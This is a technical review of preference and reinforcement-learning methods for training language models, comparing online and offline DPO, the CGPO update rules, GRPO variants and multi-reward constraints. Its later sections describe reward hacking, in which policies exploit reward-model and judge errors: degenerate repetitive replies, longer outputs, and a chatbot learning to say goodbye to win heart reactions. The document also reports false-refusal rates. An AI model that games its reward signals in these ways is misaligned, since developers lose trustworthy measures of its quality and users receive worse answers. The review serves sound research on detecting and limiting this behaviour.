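| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

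Offline DPO achieved only about half of online DPO's improvement. In maths, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. The chat results are less clear. On Arena-Hard, the run that refreshed every 10 updates ($s = 10$) scored 7.4 points below the online run with GPT-4o as the judge, but only 1.7 points below it with an older GPT-4. The reported margins of error don't cover variation between training runs.

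The right interval also depends on the task. Lanchantin and colleagues found $s = 100$ too unstable for chat. They used only 1,000 chat prompts, in batches of 32, so training would have gone through the whole set about three times between refreshes. The maths set had over 261,000 problems. The chat runs also used a smaller $\beta$, so the number of prompts may not fully explain the instability.

In maths, online DPO was more likely to collapse into very short responses, with lower rewards, when the reference policy was fixed than when it was refreshed along with the sampling model. Short responses were more often correct at the start of training, and the policy went on to make its responses too short. However, refreshing the reference removes the limit on total drift. If the reference is refreshed at every update, both log-ratios start at zero each time. Every pair then has a weight of 0.5,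 and $\beta$ only changes the step size.

Lanchantin and colleagues also trained on maths and chat together, using the answer checker for maths and the reward model for chat. All of these runs used online DPO.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 (competition maths) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 23.7 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 50.4 |
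| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 30.4 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 57.1 |

(The paper also gives AlpacaEval scores for these runs, but two of them match Arena-Hard scores elsewhere in the paper, so that column may be mislabelled.)

Training on chat alone made the model much worse at maths, and training on chat after maths erased the earlier maths gains. Mixing the tasks in each batch kept nearly all the improvement in maths, which supports CGPO's practice of training on every task at each step. The higher chat scores in the combined runs are harder to interpret, because those runs could last up to 15,000 steps and the chat-only run lasted 1,500. About half of the maths prompts in each batch produced no preference pair, so the researchers used twice as many maths prompts as chat prompts in the mixed run.

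### The cost of fresh responses

Online training can leave GPUs idle. Suppose one set of GPUs takes 60 seconds to generate and judge a batch of responses, and another takes 30 seconds to update the policy. If each set waits for the other, a step takes 90 seconds, and the training GPUs are idle for two thirds of that time. If the first set starts on the next batch during the update, a step takes 60 seconds, but each response comes from a policy one update behind the one being trained.

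Noukhovitch and colleagues found that overlapping the work in this way made training about 25% faster for a 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation model, 40% faster for an 8-billion-parameter chatbot and 68% faster for a small maths model. The final models were as good as those from ordinary online training.

Long responses cause further delays, because a batch isn't complete until its last response is. Most of the hardware can sit idle during that wait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL Flash training system, notes that adding GPUs helps little. Responses can also become stale while they wait in a queue for training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures this separately from staleness that builds up during generation, and reports that allowing older responses slowed early learning in a policy-gradient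 run. In CODPO, slow judges would make the queue longer.

The number of verdicts per update is the number of prompts times the number of samples $K$ times the number of judges $M$. With 1,024 prompts, eight samples per prompt and three judges, that is

$$1{,}024 \times 8 \times 3 = 24{,}576$$

If one judge is a program and the other two are language models, 16,384 of these verdicts need a language model call in each update, or about 9.8 million calls over 600 updates. The reward model also has to score up to 8,192 responses per update.

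CGPO runs every judge on every response, but a developer can avoid many of the language model calls by running the program first and stopping as soon as a response fails. If 40% of responses pass, about 3,277 go to the first language model. If 90% of those pass, about 2,949 go to the second. The total falls from 16,384 language model calls to about 6,200, but the developer no longer learns which other judges a failed response would have failed.

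Taking more samples improves the chance of finding a response that passes, but training on all of them may add little benefit. Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct maths response with every wrong one, and the results hardly changed.

A longer refresh interval doesn't reduce the number of verdicts either, as long as each update uses new samples. With $s = 10$, the system can generate and judge the responses for ten updates in parallel, which reduces waiting but not work. To reduce the work, a developer has to reuse responses or do more of the training offline. CGPO's 3,000 warm-up updates needed no new responses or judge verdicts.

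## Choosing the update rule: pairs, policy gradients or filtered fine-tuning

CODPO trains on only two of the responses that a developer has generated and judged for each prompt. CGPO's two other update rules are Calibrated Regularized Policy Gradient (CRPG), which trains on all the responses, and Calibrated Regularized Reward Ranking Finetuning (CRRAFT), which trains only on the best response that passed. Both did better than CODPO on most tests in the CGPO experiment, although pairwise training has matched policy gradients elsewhere.

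### CRPG: a policy gradient with zero for failures

A policy gradient makes each sampled response more or less likely according to a score. In CRPG, the score starts from the calibrated reward described earlier, $R(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big)$, which compares a response with a baseline response $\bar y$.

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so its scores for different prompts may not be comparable. If typical responses to one prompt score 5 and typical responses to another score −1, training on raw scores would favour everything the policy writes for the first prompt. The calibrated reward puts the scores for both prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, which also stops a single extreme score from dominating the update.

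Xu and colleagues take the baseline from an existing dataset or sample it from the reference policy before training. A response that scores 2 points above the reference policy's attempt has a calibrated reward of 0.88, but the same response would get only 0.12 if the baseline were an expert's answer that scored 2 points higher than it.

CRPG sets the reward to zero if any judge fails the response, and reduces it as the response becomes more likely than it was under the reference policy:

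$$\tilde R(x,y) = \max\Big\{1 - \frac{h_{\pi_\theta}(y)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\max}},\, 0\Big\} \cdot R(x,y) \cdot \mathbf{1}[(x,y) \in \Sigma]$$

With a cap of 20, a log-ratio of 5 reduces the reward by a quarter, and a log-ratio of 20 or more reduces it to zero. The update then compares each of the $n$ responses in the batch with the batch average $\bar R$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\tilde R_i - \bar R\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

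CRPG makes failed responses less likely, because their score of zero is below the average whenever any response in the batch earns a reward. The average covers the whole batch, so this happens even on prompts where every response fails, and CODPO would skip those prompts. But CRPG can also make a passing response less likely. If the batch average is 0.5, a correct answer with a reward of 0.31 has a weight of −0.19.

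The convergence theorem discussed earlier covers only CRPG. Under it, the reward shortfall and the violation rate both shrink at a polynomial rate. The paper doesn't list the "few mild assumptions" the theorem relies on or give a proof. The theorem also assumes an update without the KL factor, so it doesn't quite apply to the version above.

### CRRAFT: fine-tuning on the best passing response

CRRAFT discards every response that fails a judge or has a log-ratio above the KL cap. From the rest, it picks the response $y^*$ with the highest reward and makes it more likely, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

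$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x_i, y_i^*)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i^* \mid x_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts. The calibrated reward gives better responses more weight, whereas RAFT, the older method that CRRAFT builds on, weights all chosen responses equally. If filtering leaves no responses, CRRAFT uses the baseline response, provided it passes the judges. Otherwise, it skips the prompt.

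The earlier maths example shows how the three rules differ. Suppose its four responses make up the whole batch, training has just started, the baseline has a reward of 4.00 and CODPO uses $\beta = 0.1$. The last three columns give the weight on each response's log-probability gradient.

| Response | Maths judge | Reward | CODPO | CRPG | CRRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, answers 15 | fail | 4.75 | 0 | −0.24 | 0 |
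| B, answers −15 | pass | 4.59 | +0.05 | +0.41 | +0.64 |
| C, answers −15 | pass | 3.20 | 0 | +0.07 | 0 |
| D, answers −5/3 | fail | 2.10 | −0.05 | −0.24 | 0 |

(The CODPO column leaves out the likelihood term. The overall sizes matter little, since each rule can have its own learning rate.)

CRPG makes response A less likely, although the reward model scores it highest. CODPO and CRRAFT do not train on A. CRRAFT lowers the probability of failed responses only indirectly, by making the chosen responses more likely. But it does the least harm when a judge wrongly fails a good response, because it only loses a useful example, whereas CRPG and sometimes CODPO train the model against that response.

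The rules also differ in how they limit drift. CRPG only discourages responses above the cap, and CRRAFT only stops reinforcing them, so Xu and colleagues slightly overstate when they say that both strictly bound the KL divergence. CODPO has no cap and relies on $\beta$, which limits drift less. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap between the two log-ratios has to reach about 29 before a pair's weight falls to a tenth of its starting value. CODPO's likelihood term doesn't weaken with drift.

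### The CGPO experiment

Xu and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 warm-up model with each of the three rules, using the same five tasks, three reward models and set of judges. Each run lasted 600 updates with a batch size of 1,024.

One baseline continued offline DPO to a total of 14,000 updates. The other ran PPO from the warm-up model for 600 updates, also with a batch size of 1,024. The PPO run used no judges and scored every prompt with a single reward model trained on the merged data of the other three.

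The table gives the main results in percent. Higher is better except in the last two rows. Zero-shot prompts contain no worked examples, and four-shot prompts contain four.

| Test | Warm-up | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 13.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 18.8 | 18.3 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 75 | 79 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
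| MATH | 44 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| GSM8K | 88 | 90 | 91 | 93 | 92 | 90 |
| MBPP (coding), zero-shot | 51 | 49 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 | 51 |
| MBPP, four-shot | 57 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 55 |
| HumanEval (coding), zero-shot | 15 | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four-shot | 70 | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| ARC (school science) | 84 | 88 | 90 | 92 | 90 | 90 |
| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | 65 | 64 | 66 | 63 |
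| Engagement | 59 | 71 | 81 | 81 | 72 | 79 |
| Safety violations | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| False refusals | 16 | 17 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

PPO's zero-shot coding scores fell sharply, to 0.6% on HumanEval, or one problem out of 164. Its four-shot scores held up, so the model could evidently still program. Four-shot prompts include worked examples that show the expected form of answer, so PPO may have damaged the form of the answers more than their content. Xu and colleagues' starting model, before any DPO, had a similar gap on HumanEval, scoring 9% zero-shot and 62% four-shot.

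CODPO avoided the collapse, scoring 51% on MBPP and 57% on HumanEval, both zero-shot. It also had the fewest safety violations but the most false refusals, while the reverse was true of CRPG.

CODPO's IFEval score fell from 75% to 70%, even though one of the judges checks the kind of instruction IFEval tests. CRPG and CRRAFT used the same judge, and both their scores rose to 83%, so the problem is probably CODPO's loss, its choice of pairs or its settings.

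Xu and colleagues' results don't support their claim that CODPO is on par with or better than DPO and PPO on every benchmark except IFEval. CODPO scored nearly 7 points below PPO on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 7 points below it on Arena-Hard. On four-shot MBPP, it scored 5 points below DPO and 7 below PPO. It also scored 3 points below DPO on four-shot HumanEval, a difference of only about five problems. It refused more harmless requests than either baseline.

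The paper's broader claim that CRPG and CRRAFT beat both baselines on all benchmarks is also too strong. CRPG had more safety violations than either baseline, and CRRAFT scored below both on four-shot MBPP. The improvements over PPO in the abstract come from different update rules, so no single model achieved them all. For example, the 12.5-point gain on Arena-Hard came from CRRAFT, while the gains in maths came from CRPG.

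### Training without the judges

To find out how much the judges contributed, Xu and colleagues repeated the CRPG run without any of them. After about 180 updates, zero-shot coding scores fell sharply, much as they had with PPO. Scores on MATH, GSM8K and four-shot coding still improved, but by less than with the judges.

This is good evidence that the judges prevented the coding collapse under CRPG. The researchers removed all the judges at once, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered, although the unit tests are the obvious candidate. They report this comparison only for maths and coding, and they didn't repeat it with CODPO, so it's unclear whether pairwise training would also have collapsed without judges.

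### What else differed between the runs

Several other differences make the CGPO results hard to attribute to the update rules:

- The judges had access to correct answers and unit tests during online training, while PPO had only a reward model. Much of CGPO's lead in maths and coding may come from this extra information.
- PPO used one merged reward model and CGPO used three separate ones.
- Xu and colleagues adjusted the settings of the CGPO rules for each task, but don't describe any comparable tuning for the baselines. CODPO's own settings are unpublished and may simply have been poor.
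- The DPO baseline trained on stored responses for many more updates, so it differed from CGPO in both data and computation.
- The paper gives one training run per method, with no measure of how much a repeat would vary.
- The classifier that measured safety violations resembles Llama Guard, and the safety judge was Llama Guard 2. The safety scores may therefore favour policies that trained with that judge.

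The comparison among CRPG, CRRAFT and CODPO is the best controlled, because all three used the same starting model, prompts, reward models and judges. Even so, their policies may have drifted from the reference policy by different amounts.

### Pairs and policy gradients elsewhere

The comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues, described earlier, showed no general disadvantage to training on pairs. Online DPO and GRPO scored nearly the same in maths, and each led on one of the two chat benchmarks. With an older GPT-4 as the judge, online DPO led on both chat benchmarks. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the spread, so it is quite similar to CRPG.

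They also tested two changes that are relevant to CODPO. Combining a pairwise loss over all correct and wrong responses with the GRPO loss made no substantial difference. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred response brought no benefit in maths, where the probability of preferred responses wasn't falling much anyway. They noticed that the length-normalised form of this term, which CODPO uses, can favour shorter responses. That might have hurt CODPO on instructions that set a minimum length, though nobody has checked.

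Lanchantin and colleagues report that training on pairs with DPO often diverged suddenly. Raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits the size of updates when gradients are tiny, made this less common.

The evidence on filtered fine-tuning is mixed. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that RAFT matched or beat PPO and iterative DPO, despite training only on successful responses. In its tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the most useful change to a simple policy gradient was removing prompts on which every response was wrong. CODPO already skips such prompts, but CRPG trains on them, which may be a weakness.

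However, *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) found that GRPO beat filtered fine-tuning by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points across three prompt sets. Both methods trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a synthetic counting task, with the same prompts and answer checker. Repeating the sampling and fine-tuning for three rounds closed about 30% of the largest gap. CRRAFT samples new responses at every update, so it resembles the repeated version more than the single round, and the single-round results may understate how well it would do.

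### CRRAFT with real users

Meta later used CRRAFT with feedback from its chatbot's users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive a heart emoji (a "Love reaction"). They used it with reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. CRRAFT chose the best of four responses to each prompt over roughly 10,000 updates.

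The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for Love reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per model, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Only about one message in a thousand received a Love reaction at baseline, so the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain is wide, from about 1% to 19%. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the 0.1 weight and by 16% with the 0.3 weight.

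The model with the highest weight also learned to say goodbye too often. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Han and colleagues suggest counting the Love score only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the scores together. CGPO allows this kind of constraint. The test didn't include CRPG or CODPO, so it shows that CRRAFT works at scale but not that it is the best rule.

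### Several rewards in one policy gradient

More recent work mostly builds on GRPO. In its standard form, the weight on a response, called its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group of responses to one prompt. With several objectives, developers often add the rewards first and then apply this formula. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that this loses information. Suppose there are two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response earns nothing and the other earns a single reward, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the other response earns both rewards, the advantages are exactly the same. CODPO's pairs have a similar weakness.

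GDPO standardises each reward separately before adding them, so earning both rewards gives an advantage of +1.41 instead of +0.71. It then rescales the advantages across the batch. On a tool-use task, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting over five runs with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. A simpler change, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, produced no correctly formatted responses in this test.

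The same study also tested a way to give one objective priority. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. The length limit was easier to learn than the maths, and reducing its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the result. So they gave the length reward only to correct answers. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the results were:

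| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

This resembles CRPG's rule that a failed response gets no reward, but it is less strict, because a correct answer that is too long still gets the reward for correctness. With length as a CGPO judge, that answer would fail. If 55% of responses were correct and 14% were short enough, independently of each other, only about 8% would pass both judges. With four samples per prompt, CODPO would then skip about 72% of prompts. Giving rewards in stages is therefore a good option when the policy rarely meets one of the requirements.

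Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, applied a similar rule to programming. A reward model scored the policy's reasoning, but the score counted only if the code passed all its tests. This gave the policy something to learn from even when every response passed. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 58.5 over several coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9 for GRPO with rewards only for passing tests and correct formatting. Adding the reasoning score helped, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the score from the effect of counting it only when the code passed.

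Researchers have not agreed on how to balance the rewards. *MO-GRPO* (2025) rescales them so that none dominates because of its units, while *CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps the developer's weights and adjusts for correlations between rewards. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that conflicting rewards can interfere with each other under GDPO because it still weights them.

### Limits on the average in GRPO

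A developer can also put Lagrange multipliers into GRPO, as *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) does. The obvious version subtracts the penalty from the reward before standardising, and Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, shows why this fails. Let $p_i$ be the estimated probability that a response to a harmful request gives real help. If the basic reward is $1 - p_i$ and the penalty is $\lambda p_i$, then

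$$r_i = 1 - (1 + \lambda)\, p_i, \qquad A_i = -\frac{(1+\lambda)\big(p_i - \mathrm{mean}(p)\big)}{(1+\lambda)\, \mathrm{std}(p)}$$

The factor $1 + \lambda$ cancels, so the multiplier has no effect on these prompts, however large it becomes. Han tested this on a small Qwen model that answers questions about images. The multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the model gave harmful help on 10.2% of test prompts, compared with 8.9% for GRPO without limits.

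One solution is to standardise the reward and the cost separately and apply the multiplier afterwards. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) used this approach to train language-model agents for clinical tasks. Han found that standardising wasn't enough when the scorer's average was wrong. The scorer put the refusal rate on harmless prompts at 18% when it was really 2%. The limit was 10%, so the multiplier kept pushing the policy to refuse less even though it was already within the limit. This worked against the limit on harmful help, and the harm rate fell only to 7.6%.

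If the scorer overstates a rate by $b$ and the multiplier settles between its minimum and maximum, the true rate settles at the limit minus $b$. Here that would be $10\% - 16\% = -6\%$, which is impossible, so the multiplier couldn't settle between those bounds.

Han corrected the scores used for the penalty and the limit, using labels from a stronger language model on the policy's training responses. About 200 labels per question were enough to reduce the error in the average to about one percentage point. Han kept the original scores for the basic reward, because the correction gives many different responses the same score. With both repairs, harmful help fell to 4.8%, averaged over three training runs. False refusals on 100 held-out harmless prompts rose from 1.3% to 4%.

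CODPO has no multiplier, so neither problem affects it directly. But if a developer added one by ranking the passing responses on $r - \lambda c$, they would need an accurate estimate of the average cost to adjust $\lambda$.

### When pairs are still a reasonable choice

A pairwise loss needs only the order of two responses, so it suits cases where a reward model ranks responses well but the sizes of its scores mean little. CODPO avoids the problems with standardising and adding rewards, but it ignores how large the differences in reward are.

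DPO also takes less memory than GRPO, because its gradient step needs only two responses per prompt rather than the whole group. In experiments by Noukhovitch and colleagues, online DPO was less affected than PPO by training on older responses. A team that generates responses on separate hardware, or already has a working DPO system, may reasonably prefer pairs.

CRPG has the better record within CGPO on maths and coding tasks judged by reliable programs. CRRAFT did best on the chat benchmarks, and it is the safest of the three when judges often reject good responses. CGPO lets a developer use a different rule for each task, such as CRPG for coding and CRRAFT for chat, but Xu and colleagues used a single rule for all five tasks in each run.

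A developer considering CODPO should compare it with one of the other rules in a short training run, using the same judges and the same number of sampled responses. They should pay particular attention to formatting instructions and harmless requests that sound dangerous, because training with CODPO made the starting model worse on both.

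## How reward hacking differs between offline and online training

All three CGPO update rules sample new responses during training, so each can exploit errors in the judges and reward models. Offline DPO can't search for those errors because it never scores the responses the model learns to write. It fails instead by exaggerating patterns in its stored pairs and by giving probability to responses that the pairs don't cover. Online training can correct both faults, but only if its judges and reward models detect them.

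### Three replies, trained offline and online

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. A is good, B is poor and C repeats the same phrase over and over. The stored data contain one pair, in which people preferred A to B. The table gives the probability of each reply and the DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 |
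| Good outcome | 72% | 8% | 20% | 0.589 |
| Bad outcome | 18% | 2% | 80% | 0.589 |

The bad outcome is an example of the likelihood displacement described earlier. A leads B by 9 to 1 in both outcomes, so the offline DPO loss is the same for both. Which one training reaches depends on how the network generalises. If A is longer than B, and most preferred responses in the dataset are also the longer ones, the policy can lower its loss by writing longer replies to every prompt.

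With online training, a policy that has reached the bad outcome writes at least one C in 96% of pairs of samples, and one A and one C in 29%. Training on the pairs with one A and one C makes C less likely if the reward model ranks A above C, but even more likely if it wrongly ranks C above A. Offline training would not be affected by that error, because it never scores C.

The correction also weakens as C becomes more probable. Once C has a probability of 99%, only about 2% of pairs contain anything else. CODPO has a similar problem when a judge fails C. At the same probability, with four samples per prompt, all four would be C about 96% of the time, and CODPO would skip the prompt.

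### Over-optimisation curves for reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy exploits a reward model. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at that scale, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

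The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed one formula for PPO and another for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score:

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. For PPO, the gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. It falls back to its starting level when $d$ is $e$ times as large, at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. For best-of-$n$, this happens at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

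Larger proxy reward models and more labels led to better gold scores. Policy size made little difference to when the gold score began to fall, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence, so it worked much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

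Random error explains part of the gap between the two scores. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent error, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. The share of any improvement that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

With equal variances, half of the improvement is real. But quality never falls under this model, so something else must explain the decline, such as errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

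These experiments used a single reward, but the formula suggests what happens when a developer adds two rewards together. Suppose two independent objectives each have a quality variance of 1, and their reward models have error variances of 1 and 9. Then only 2/12, or about 17%, of any improvement in the total score is real. With the more accurate reward model alone, the share would be 50%, so adding an inaccurate reward model can make the score much less reliable. CGPO avoids this problem by using one reward model per task.

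Even with separate reward models, it is hard to decide when to stop training. Xu and colleagues point out that each reward model has its own flaws, so a single stopping point can hurt some tasks. Suppose two tasks follow the PPO formula with $a = 2$, and $b$ is 1 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Their gold scores peak at KL divergences of about 7 and 20. If KL divergence grows equally on both tasks, stopping at the first peak leaves the second task 9% short of its best possible gain, and stopping at the second peak leaves the first task 18% short.

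### The same decline without a reward model

Offline methods produce overoptimisation curves similar to those from online training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses, and SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each loss and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

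Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference policy. Many runs with a weak KL constraint peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao's PPO formula fitted the results well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$, so the fit isn't evidence that the cause was the same.

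Neither the DPO loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs had much relationship with its win rate, so these statistics were of little use for detecting reward hacking. Preferred responses also became less likely during training, but win rates initially improved as this happened, so a falling likelihood isn't always a bad sign.

Rafailov and colleagues found evidence of both offline faults. To look for exaggerated patterns, they measured how well a response's length predicted its log-ratio. Length explained more of the variation in log-ratios for weaker models and for models with a tighter KL constraint. They suggest that a policy relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or must stay close to the reference model. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in win rates, so length wasn't the only pattern the policies had exaggerated.

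To study responses outside the data, the researchers trained a small recurrent network on a single preference pair in a toy problem with three possible actions at each step. With all three losses, sequences outside the pair gained substantial probability, while those in the pair became less likely.

They also describe a case with three responses in which one label marks the first as better than the second and another marks it as worse. If the reference policy finds these two equally likely, the loss is lowest whenever they stay equally likely. A policy can therefore move nearly all its probability to the third response without increasing the loss. Pooling labels for helpfulness and harmlessness can produce contradictions like this, so the same problem should arise when training on several objectives. The experiments used one preference label per pair.

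Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, found that DPO widened the margin between preferred and rejected responses mainly by making the rejected ones less likely. The average length of a Mistral-7B model's responses on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 790 to 1,347. They argue that lowering the rejected response's probability is easier because the preferred response's probability can't exceed 1. This limit is unlikely to matter early in training. A preferred response with a log-probability of −45 could gain up to 45, and with $\beta = 0.1$ that gain alone would reduce the loss to about 0.01.

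### Online and offline training from the same preferences

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared offline and online training using the same loss, IPO, and the same preferences. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline policies trained directly on these labels, while the online policies trained on a smaller preference model's comparisons of their fresh responses. The smaller model was itself trained on the gold model's labels, so online training had no additional information about what the gold model preferred.

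Performance rose and then declined with both offline and online training, but online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was clearest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning doesn't explain it, because the researchers tried many settings offline and only one set online. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL divergence to compare different algorithms, which weakens the comparison at equal divergence but doesn't affect the comparison of peak heights.

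Tang and colleagues then tested whether online training did better because its data covered more responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. This brought little improvement except on the chat dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run, so a pair is evidently most useful while the policy still writes responses like the ones in it. A little shuffling did no harm, which fits the earlier finding that online DPO still works with slightly old responses.

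Training offline on better responses didn't close the gap with online training either. When both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, offline training barely improved on the starting model. It worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

Offline policies also learned to rank 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly. Online policies stayed at about 50% or slightly below, but they wrote better responses. This gap in quality shrank only slowly as policies got larger.

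During online training, the preference model became less accurate on fresh pairs as the policy moved away from the preference model's training data. Its corrections therefore became less reliable, which may explain part of the eventual decline.

The researchers trained separate policies for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the study doesn't show whether online training keeps its advantage when one policy learns both. CODPO might gain more from fresh samples than these policies did, because some of its judges use correct answers and unit tests, which preference data don't contain.

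### Constraint drift in stored pairs

Liu and Yan studied offline DPO with a second objective. Each dataset had recorded preferences and a separate criterion, such as correctness or length. They call a pair a conflict pair if the preferred response does worse on the criterion, and a matching pair otherwise. Conflict pairs push the policy towards doing worse on the criterion, and matching pairs push it back. If the conflict pairs have the stronger effect, the policy gets worse on the criterion, which they call constraint drift.

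They estimate the balance before training. If a share $p$ of the pairs are in conflict, the ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{(1-p) \times \text{average cost reduction in matching pairs}}{p \times \text{average cost increase in conflict pairs}}$$

A ratio below 1 predicts drift. In the GSM8K data, where $p$ is 71%, the cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average cost differences are therefore equal, so the ratio is $0.29/0.71 \approx 0.41$.

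Liu and Yan tested the prediction by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on six datasets, with different weights on the conflict pairs. The table compares ordinary DPO with training on the matching pairs alone. ARC contains school science questions, and Math-Calc uses GSM8K problems with a preference for more calculation.

| Dataset | Cost | Ratio $\rho$ | Change with ordinary DPO | Change without conflict pairs |
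|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Length in characters | 0.71 | +20 | −46 |
| TL;DR | Length in characters | 0.59 | +1.0 | −5.1 |
| GSM8K | Chance of a wrong answer | 0.40 | +5.9 points | −13.8 points |
| ARC | Chance of a wrong answer | 0.72 | +1.9 points | −11.6 points |
| Math-Calc | Chance of a wrong answer | 0.80 | +2.6 points | −13.6 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety cost | 1 or more | −0.003 | −0.004 |

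The ratio correctly predicted the direction in all six cases, but it was less accurate in predicting how much weight conflict pairs should have. On GSM8K it suggested an average weight of 0.40, but the cost kept rising unless the weight was below about 0.27. The suggested weight was also too high on three other datasets.

The size of the drift is uncertain because a second table in the paper gives different figures for ordinary DPO, 12.9 points on GSM8K and 59 characters on HelpSteer2, without explaining the difference. Both tables compare only the probabilities of the two stored responses, so they can show an exaggerated pattern in the data but not a shift towards responses outside it.

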